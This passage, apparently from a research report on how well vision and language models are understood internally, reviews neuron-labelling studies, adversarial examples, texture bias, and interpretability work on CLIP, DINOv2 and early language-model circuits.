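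The comparison shows that a network of roughly InceptionV1's size can learn from the same photographs without its last layer looking like a jumble. It is weaker evidence about why InceptionV1's last layer does, because ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in several ways at once. Superposition also depends on the number of neurons in each layer, which can differ between networks with the same number of weights. Changing one part of the design at a time would show which change makes the neurons clearer.

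ConvNeXt could have clear neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers probably compress features in the running total between layers but not in their neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Unlike InceptionV1, ConvNeXt also has such a running total, so the same could be true of it if the argument applies to image classifiers.

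A complete set of labels would also leave most of the computation unexplained, bringing the network only to grade 1. Cammarata's team does study connections, as in its rereading of the car circuit, but that is one circuit. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

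DeepTech深科技 noted the day after the essay spread that nobody had independently reproduced its results. The technical responses since then have concentrated on language models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), for example, tested 23 language models and no image classifiers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) independently support studying the neurons of language models directly. Their support makes Cammarata's general approach more credible, but it cannot confirm that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V or that the redesigned classifier is as clear as he says.

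Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its core product, according to Longterm Wiki, is Ember, which gives customers access to the internal workings of AI models, and such tools are more attractive if people can understand those workings. But Cammarata is retracting a well-known finding of his own, and he has published the redesigned network for others to browse, which should make the labels fairly easy to check.

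A forecast could treat this case as an avoidable delay or as a project that has not succeeded. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent about six years working around a problem that better network designs were already reducing, and a better diagnosis could have saved much of that time. But the network he says he mostly understands is not the one the Circuits team set out to explain in 2018, so its clearer neurons do not make the original project a success.

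In 2020, researchers said they could interpret about 24% of the late-layer neurons in InceptionV1. By 2026, one researcher judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of a redesigned network to be interpretable. But most of the weights in both networks' late layers remained unexplained, as did the complete path from pixels to a label.

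## How far texture bias and adversarial examples were explained

Researchers interpret neurons partly to explain what a network does, including its mistakes. A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and many classifiers appear to recognize objects more by surface texture than by shape. A complete explanation of either behaviour would reach grade 3, because it would predict when a network goes wrong.

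### Changes too small to see

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in the same 2013 paper that questioned the meaning of single neurons. They started with a picture x, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a wrong label l. Then they searched for the smallest change r for which

f(x + r) = l,

where f is the classifier and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They always found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet labelled a random selection of their altered photographs "ostrich", although a typical pixel had changed by less than 1% of its range.

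Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them almost unreadable, but adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Some adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including one trained on entirely different pictures. With somewhat stronger changes, that network misclassified 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

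Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every picture, just as rational numbers lie near every number. They acknowledged that they did not understand this deeply. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. Multiplying the eight limits gives a factor of about 790,000, which is large enough to allow for adversarial examples but does not show that they exist or explain why different networks should share them.

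### Many tiny changes that add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in an InceptionV1 input, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by only 0.007, but always in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by

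150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5.

If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03. This explains why a calculated change does harm when random noise does almost none.

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The attack needs only one step:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the picture, η is the change made to it, y is the correct label, θ is the network's weights, and J is the error that training tries to reduce. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient is positive or negative, and ε sets the size of the change. With ε at 0.007, adding η to a photograph changed InceptionV1's label from "panda" with 58% confidence to "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

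The formula also made it practical to defend networks by training them on adversarial examples. This method, called adversarial training, is still the dominant defence. One network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples before Goodfellow and colleagues trained it this way, and 17.9% afterwards.

Later tests counted against the linear account. A network with ReLUs is exactly linear only while no ReLU switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many of these switches, more than a path in a random direction does. Attacks that recalculate the gradient after each of many small steps also work better than the one-step formula, which should not happen if the network were linear over the whole distance. The output can still rise steadily across many linear pieces, so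 these results weaken the assumption that the network is linear along the path more than the idea that tiny changes add up.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data as much as to the network. Photographs may contain patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can then alter them.

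For a task with two labels, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of

y × f(x)

is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. Suppose that a feature for visible ears averages 1.0 and an attacker can lower it by 0.2. It is still useful at 0.8. If a faint pixel pattern averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it ends up at −0.2 and points to the wrong label. It is useful but not robust.

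To find out whether such features exist, the team trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a wrong label, altered the picture imperceptibly until the network gave that label, and then relabeled the picture to match. To a person, the altered pictures look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The team trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on part of ImageNet.

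| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call a normal dog a frog and be wrong every time. The new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned the invisible patterns of frogs from altered pictures of dogs, and those patterns must also occur in normal pictures of frogs.

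In the reverse experiment, the team built training pictures that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. The theory also explains that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar invisible patterns. Of five network designs tested, those that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

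Ilyas and colleagues wrote that as long as a network relies on non-robust features (predictive patterns that tiny changes to an image can disrupt), no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. If they are right, interpretability researchers cannot solve this problem just by working on it longer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) is less pessimistic, and proposes that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

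### Features and bugs

Distill published several replies to the experiment. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that the alterations can also add faint traces of visible features. A simple classifier limited to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the pictures with random wrong labels, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training with fixed wrong labels. The 63.3% accuracy reached with random labels is therefore too high an estimate of what invisible patterns can do alone, but the 43.7% reached with fixed labels still holds.

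In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples meant to fool only one network. He trained ten extra networks and searched for changes that fooled the target network but not the other ten. The changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these examples, the new network classified only 2.5% of normal pictures correctly. The examples exploited quirks of one network and contained nothing useful for classifying normal pictures.

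Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A good classifier for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. The trained network memorized the wrong labels, and afterwards a change of 0.01 was enough to flip almost every answer. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause, and their original paper includes this caveat. Nakkiran's examples did not transfer, which fits the group's account of transfer well.

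The effect's existence is more certain than its size. When Nakkiran repeated the original experiment with ordinary adversarial examples and a limit on the change to each pixel, the network reached 23.7% accuracy on normal pictures and followed the visible objects more often than the invisible patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are generally useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", so the question is now how much each account explains rather than which one is right.

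### Robustness and theory by 2026

Robustness has improved but remains far below human level. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network with 94.8% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures gets 0% right when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. One of the most robust networks gets 71.1% right under the same limit, though a better attack might lower that figure. The paper also reports that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

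Their own explanation is geometric. They used gradients to collect images that a network confidently calls, say, "cat", and measured in how many directions those images vary:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a dimension of 2, and if one of them has no variance the dimension is 1. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a dimension of about 10. For the standard network, the images it confidently assigns to one class have a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and most of them look like noise. A region that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every picture, so an attacker never has far to go. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, down to about 250 dimensions. Nobody had trained these networks to shrink the regions, however, so the correlation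 does not show that large regions cause the weakness. They may just be another way of describing it.

A different proposal comes from interpretability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that overlapping features give an attacker an opening. In the earlier example with a car, a dog and a boat in two dimensions, adding the dog and boat features at half strength to a car gives

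(1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) + 0.5 × (−0.5, −0.87) = (0.5, 0).

The car detector now reads half its former value and the other two detectors read zero, so no one can tell from the detectors what happened. With hundreds of features, an attacker could use many of them very faintly. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In a real 18-layer classifier, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to robustness. If Cammarata is right that superposition explains little of what happens in image classifiers, this account is much less convincing.

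Mathematicians have asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes some theorems showing that even a perfect classifier must have them if the pictures are spread widely enough through the space of possible images, and another showing that they are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of that space. The changes that fool networks do not fool people, which suggests that real photographs are an avoidable case. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that even convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Those networks have learned nothing from data, so useful patterns in photographs cannot be the whole explanation.

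### A cat with an elephant's skin

By 2018 there was already evidence that classifiers might not need to combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, though many researchers had assumed until then that they did. One network processed patches of at most 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant patches to one another, yet the correct ImageNet label was among its top five predictions 70% of the time.

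Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape against texture directly. They used an image-stylizing technique to give the object in one picture the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images from 16 categories and scored the answers as follows:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

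Shape bias counts only the answers that match either shape or texture, so a network that gives 150 shape answers, 450 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 150 ÷ 600 = 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet and 31.2% for InceptionV1. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, had a shape bias of 22.1% and classified the cat as an Indian elephant.

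The team suspected that the training pictures caused the texture bias, since texture alone is often enough to identify an ImageNet photograph. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The same design can therefore learn to rely on texture or shape, depending heavily on the data. This is a stronger result than the original comparison with people, because the team changed a suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it.

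### What the cue-conflict test measured

Almost seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenged the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). What the test treats as texture also includes colour and pieces of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

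Their alternative is to remove one kind of information at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall or local shape, smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then identified the altered pictures. The table shows their accuracy as a share of their accuracy on the original pictures.

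| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell little when texture was removed but a great deal when the small squares were moved. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape. The larger models in the table, an image transformer and CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, performed more like people. Better training alone more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the 36 squares, so size is not the only reason. The training data also matter. Networks for satellite images relied more on texture, and those for medical images relied more on colour.

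This test also has weaknesses. Its scores partly measure general resilience to damaged pictures, because people's scores fell less than the basic ResNet-50's under every condition, and people cannot rely less on every type of feature. Shuffling also creates new edges. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture crowded with bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of each bottle local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognizes small pieces well but makes limited use of how they fit together.

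*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with the shape-bias score, which leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When ImageNet classifiers could choose among all 1,000 labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. On new images with clearer shapes and textures, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, almost exactly neutral. But Kim and colleagues had selected shapes and textures that networks could recognize about equally well, which partly accounts for a score near the middle. On the same images, all three CLIP-like models they tested preferred shape, while the older test showed a clear preference in only one.

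### Explanations without neurons

Most of this evidence came from changing pictures, retraining networks and recording their answers. Neither Ilyas et al. nor Geirhos et al. needed to know what any particular neuron detects. The linear account uses gradients, which depend on the weights, but it doesn't involve interpreting neurons either. The main exception is superposition, which was proposed as an explanation late in the debate.

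The Circuits team labeled some neurons in InceptionV1 as detectors of fur and other textures, and others as detectors of curves, dog heads and car wheels. These labels suggest that the network detects both texture and shape. They don't show which one decides the answer when texture and shape conflict, because the team traced no circuit all the way to the network's final classification. Labels help even less with adversarial examples, because people write them after looking at pictures and would tend to miss a pattern that nobody can see.

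A forecast should therefore treat the share of labelled neurons and the number of explained behaviours as separate quantities, because progress on one has not reliably brought progress on the other. Experiments on behaviour can produce useful partial explanations within a few years, as those with the repainted ImageNet did, even before researchers understand most of a network's weights. But the central question can stay open for a long time when researchers disagree about what their tests measure.

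Between 2013 and 2026, researchers partly explained texture bias and adversarial examples, but they did not account for any measured share of a network's neurons or weights. They still disagreed about the main cause of adversarial examples and about how much classifiers rely on texture.

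## Whether larger and newer vision models became easier to understand

Vision models kept changing while researchers studied AlexNet and InceptionV1. The newer ones are larger, are trained on as many as hundreds of millions of pictures, and often use transformers instead of convolution. Researchers had two reasons to hope these changes would make models easier to understand. A larger network might have room to give each feature its own neuron. Models trained on more data also make mistakes more like people's, which suggests they may rely on features people would recognize.

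### A test with nine models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger and newer vision models are easier to understand. For each neuron, participants saw nine examples that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and predicted which of two new photographs activates it more. Borowski and colleagues had used the same kind of task on InceptionV1.

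The nine models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. They included vision transformers, pairs of similar models trained on 1 million and 400 million pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The team picked 767 neurons by drawing a random layer and then a random neuron within it, so that wide late layers would not dominate the sample. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers, and 76,000 of those passed the quality checks.

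With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below InceptionV1. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to how often people were right. Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did for every model where the team tried them.

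The 80% score overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of a neuron's range. The team repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic images they fell almost to chance.

The largest of the nine models was also small for 2023, when the biggest vision transformer had 22 billion weights. The team could not test that transformer, which its developers had not released, but thought that adding more models was unlikely to change the results much.

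### An automatic score for 835 models

Testing every neuron in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000, by the team's estimate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates

lean = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples.

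It then converts the difference between the two leans into a probability of answering correctly:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (lean of the right photograph − lean of the wrong one))).

The constant k adjusts the program's confidence to match human answers. If the leans are 0.3 and −0.2 and k is 6, the score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.95. A neuron's final score is the average over 20 pairs of photographs.

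These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results on the same neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human answers would allow. The team also used the program to predict which untested neurons in two networks would be the clearest and least clear, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

The program then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the average score peaked after the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined as accuracy improved.

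The team suspects that a network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a low score may only mean that a neuron detects something hard to see in a handful of pictures. The ResNet-50 also scored above chance before training, when its neurons had learned nothing. The score therefore measures how similar the pictures that activate a neuron most are to each other, which is only part of grade 1.

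### Whether Cammarata's ConvNeXt contradicts these results

Cammarata estimated that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in his retrained ConvNeXt are interpretable, based on whether he judged each neuron to have a single meaning. The 2023 test, in which ConvNeXt did poorly, measured whether participants could predict which photograph activates a neuron, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

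A neuron can pass either test and fail the other. The strong examples for InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron would include both cats and cars, so a participant could correctly pick a new photograph of a cat without knowing what cats and cars have in common. If the neuron detects a V shape, participants might miss the shape among foxes, flames and cars, and a program that compares whole pictures probably would too.

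The percentages are not comparable either. If people always answered correctly for clear neurons and guessed on the rest, a score of 80% would mean that 60% of the neurons were clear:

(0.6 × 100%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 80%.

The studies also used different networks and layers. The ConvNeXt in the 2023 study had about 13 times as many weights as Cammarata's network, and the neurons studied came from many depths. The automatic scores only partly support the idea that deep layers are the clearest. Across the 835 models, the scores fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily, then dropped again in the last tenth.

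Wider layers scored higher for interpretability, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons forces features to share them (superposition). But the team that reported this warned that wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth, so the result is weak evidence for superposition. Cammarata, by contrast, found even his smallest networks understandable.

Both sides could therefore be right. Larger and newer models do not automatically become easier for outsiders to understand, but an expert with better tools may find a particular design easier. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement other people can see by giving outside participants the harder version of the 2023 task, with neurons from Cammarata's network and from InceptionV1.

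### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Changing what a model learns from may matter more than making it larger. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, has one network for pictures and one for text. Training makes their outputs similar when a picture and a caption belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the closest.

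Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described neurons in its image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The team called such neurons multimodal and compared them to neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person's face and name. A face detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, barely reacted to drawings or text.

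The team checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layers of CLIP models and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable. With a sample that small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Even the low end is far above the figure of about 24% that the Circuits team, which included some of the same people, had reported for InceptionV1's late layers.

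The 2023 human test offers some support. In both CLIP models it covered, people could predict neurons in later layers more easily than those in earlier layers. This pattern was much weaker in models with the same architectures trained on ImageNet. CLIP's overall scores were no better than theirs, which suggests that its early layers were harder to understand.

Some of CLIP's mixed neurons respond to things that seem suspiciously related, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues wondered whether such a neuron starts from a superficial overlap and then extends in several directions. Cammarata, a co-author, proposed a similar idea, recursive generalization, in 2026.

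Neuron labels also didn't account for some of CLIP's abilities. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the model could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons that would explain it.

### The attack with a written word

If a neuron in CLIP responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on a picture might make CLIP label the picture as that object. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to piggy banks and to dollar signs, and wrote "$$$" over photographs of other things. CLIP then labelled 36% of them "piggy bank". The word "trash", which they also chose by examining neurons, covered less than 8% of the pixels but made CLIP label 95% of test photographs as waste containers. Handwritten labels stuck to real objects often changed CLIP's answer too.

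This is one of the clearest cases in which neuron labels predicted a vision model's mistakes, but the team did not find the attack through neuron labels alone. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed it after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify pictures. The team also found effective words, including "shark" and "pizza", by trying the names of ImageNet labels. A researcher who knew only that CLIP could read text in pictures might have found much of the weakness without looking inside the model.

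Goh and colleagues came closer than the Circuits team had to tracing a complete path from neurons to labels. They built a simple classifier that used an average of only three CLIP neurons for each ImageNet label, and the correct label was among its top five 56% of the time. Its weights are easy to read, but they show how someone could use CLIP's neurons to classify pictures, not how CLIP computes their activations.

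### Describing CLIP's output in text

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP that process pictures with a vision transformer, which cuts each picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, collects the information for the final output. As in a language model, the output is the sum of a starting vector and the attention and feed-forward updates from every layer.

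Each attention update is a sum over attention heads, which each compute their own attention shares. The team replaced some of the updates with their averages over many pictures. Replacing all the feed-forward updates reduced ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1%, and only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect. That left the 64 heads in those four layers to describe.

CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, so text can serve as a label for a head's output. An algorithm searched a list of 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, for the one that accounted for the most variation in a head's output. It then subtracted that description's contribution and repeated the process. The descriptions chosen for one head were about colours, those for another were about shapes, and those for a third were about the number of things in the picture. Other heads had no clear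 theme.

When the team kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and averaged out everything else, accuracy was still 72.8%. That result is limited evidence that the descriptions capture what the heads do, because each head in that version of CLIP passes on only 64 numbers, and almost any 60 suitable directions would preserve most of its output. The comparison with random directions is better evidence, since the descriptions outperformed them however many were tested, down to ten.

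The labels also helped improve CLIP's accuracy on photographs of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land. Accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 47.7% to 72.9% after the team switched off the direct contributions of heads labelled as detecting locations. Removing random heads instead raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The improvement was much smaller in the largest model, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

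Gandelsman and colleagues analysed only what each head adds directly to the output. A head labelled "locations" may recognize Paris by the Eiffel Tower, but its label does not explain how the earlier layers recognized the tower.

A later comparison offers some evidence that scale makes attention heads easier to understand, even if it doesn't do the same for neurons. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) scored how entangled the heads' properties are in six models. The two larger models were less entangled, scoring 0.34 and 0.36, while the four smaller ones scored between 0.44 and 0.54. The evidence is limited because it covers only six models and ChatGPT supplied most of the labels. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* notes that researchers have hardly tried text descriptions of this kind beyond CLIP, and have mostly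 used them for simple concepts such as colour and location.

### Concepts in a model trained without labels

DINOv2, a vision transformer from 2023, learned from pictures without labels or captions. People have since used it to classify pictures, outline objects and estimate distances. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's output and obtained 32,000 features, which they call concepts. Using at most about eight concepts per token, the autoencoder reproduced over 88% of the variation in the activations. That figure doesn't measure how many of the 32,000 concepts have a label that anyone has checked.

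The team then looked at which concepts matter for which task. The top 50 concepts for outlining objects all respond to edges and contours. The top concepts for estimating distance fall into three main groups, which respond to perspective lines, to shadows, and to places where fine detail meets a smooth area. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which suggests that some findings apply across very different networks.

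For classification, many labels depend on what the team calls an "Elsewhere" concept. The one for rabbits is active almost everywhere in a picture except on the rabbit, but it disappears if someone removes the rabbit. A heat map of this concept would highlight the background and wrongly suggest that the model recognizes rabbits by the grass around them. Covering parts of the picture shows that the concept depends on the rabbit.

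This version of DINOv2 also has four register tokens, an addition to vision transformers that Darcet and colleagues proposed in 2023. Registers don't correspond to any patch of the picture, and the network can use them to process information about the picture as a whole. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts that are active only on registers. These concepts respond to properties such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Only one concept was active exclusively on the class token, although that token also represents the whole picture.

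### The shape of DINOv2's representations

A sparse autoencoder is built on the assumption that only a few features are active at once and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2 only partly fits these assumptions. Many of its concepts point in similar directions, and some pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in opposite directions. Three concepts for position are active across the entire data set.

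They propose that each token is a sum of mixtures. Suppose that one attention head mixes "fox" at (0, 0) with "rabbit" at (4, 0), and another mixes "white" at (0, 0) with "brown" at (0, 2). Attention shares add up to 1, so a token that is 75% rabbit and 50% brown ends up at

0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 1).

Every possible token lies in a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. Geometers call a shape built this way a Minkowski sum. In this picture, a concept is a corner or a region, and pushing a token past "rabbit" moves it to a point the network never produces.

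If the proposal is right, it creates a problem for sparse autoencoders. The same rectangle is also the sum of a line 3 long and a smaller rectangle 1 wide and 2 high. Someone who sees only the finished shape cannot tell which pieces the network used. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and conclude that researchers would need to look at the attention shares and earlier layers as well.

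The researchers themselves call the evidence for the proposal preliminary. Mixtures of about ten reference points reconstructed a picture's tokens as well as the autoencoder did, but the method chose new reference points for each picture, while the autoencoder used the same 32,000 concepts for all of them. The description of the geometry is also unsettled. In an interview with Lang (2026) in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, Fel still emphasized nearly perpendicular features, although the DINOv2 paper reports departures from that arrangement.

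### From release to explanation

The table gives the time from each model's release to the most detailed account of its internals covered so far.

| Model | Release | Most detailed account | Delay in years | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Autumn 2012 | Bau and colleagues, April 2017 | 4.5 | Labels for about 37% of convolutional neurons |
| InceptionV1 | September 2014 | *Curve Circuits*, January 2021 | 6.3 | Weights of a few hundred neurons |
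| CLIP | January 2021 | Gandelsman and colleagues, October 2023 | 2.8 | Text descriptions of 64 attention heads |
| DINOv2 | April 2023 | Fel and colleagues, October 2025 | 2.5 | Concepts in the output, many without checked labels |

The delays became shorter, but the later accounts also reached a lower grade of understanding. Only the InceptionV1 work reached grade 2, for a small part of the network, and it took the longest. The accounts of CLIP and DINOv2 mostly reach grade 1, and better ones may still appear, which would lengthen their delays. A fair comparison would measure the time to grade 2 for all three models. By December 2026, CLIP had gone 5.9 years without reaching it, and DINOv2 3.7 years.

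The delays also depend on when people started. OpenAI described CLIP's neurons within two months because it had built the model and already had the tools. Fel told Lang that his group spent three months inspecting the concepts in one leading vision model, much less than the 2.5 years in the table. Better tools evidently save time on labels, but there is no similar evidence that they save time on weights.

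Fel has said that on good days he thinks what researchers learn about one network helps with the next, as in comparative anatomy, but on bad days he fears they must "start all over again every time there is a new model". The recurring detectors support the first view, but CLIP's word-reading neurons support the second, because nothing in InceptionV1 would have led anyone to expect them. Fel has since joined Goodfire, where he hopes to find the algorithm that such networks carry out, though he says researchers do not yet know how to read it.

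Between 2021 and 2025, researchers judged 76% of a small sample of CLIP's late neurons interpretable, wrote text descriptions of 64 attention heads, and extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2's output. But they left most of both models' weights and the computations of their earlier layers unexplained.

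## How far language models are understood, by the same measures

Researchers have about five years of results on how large language models work internally. Many of the most important appeared in October and November 2026. These concern models far larger than any vision model studied neuron by neuron. Qwen3-32B, for example, has about 32 billion weights, about 4,700 times as many as InceptionV1. The same four grades of understanding apply, from labelling a unit to accounting for the whole network.

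### From induction heads to attribution graphs

Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns, were among the first parts of a language model that researchers understood well. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that these heads form suddenly during training, at the same time as the model gets better at using earlier text to predict later text. Experiments on small models without feed-forward layers showed that the heads cause much of this improvement. For larger models, the evidence was only correlational. Potts credits the discovery with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers.

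Later in 2022, another group explained how the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "After Anna and Ben left the shop, Ben handed the keys to" with the indirect object, "Anna". The circuit they found contains more than two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this is a very complex circuit for a simple behaviour, and that the group did not try to explain the feed-forward layers, where the neurons are.

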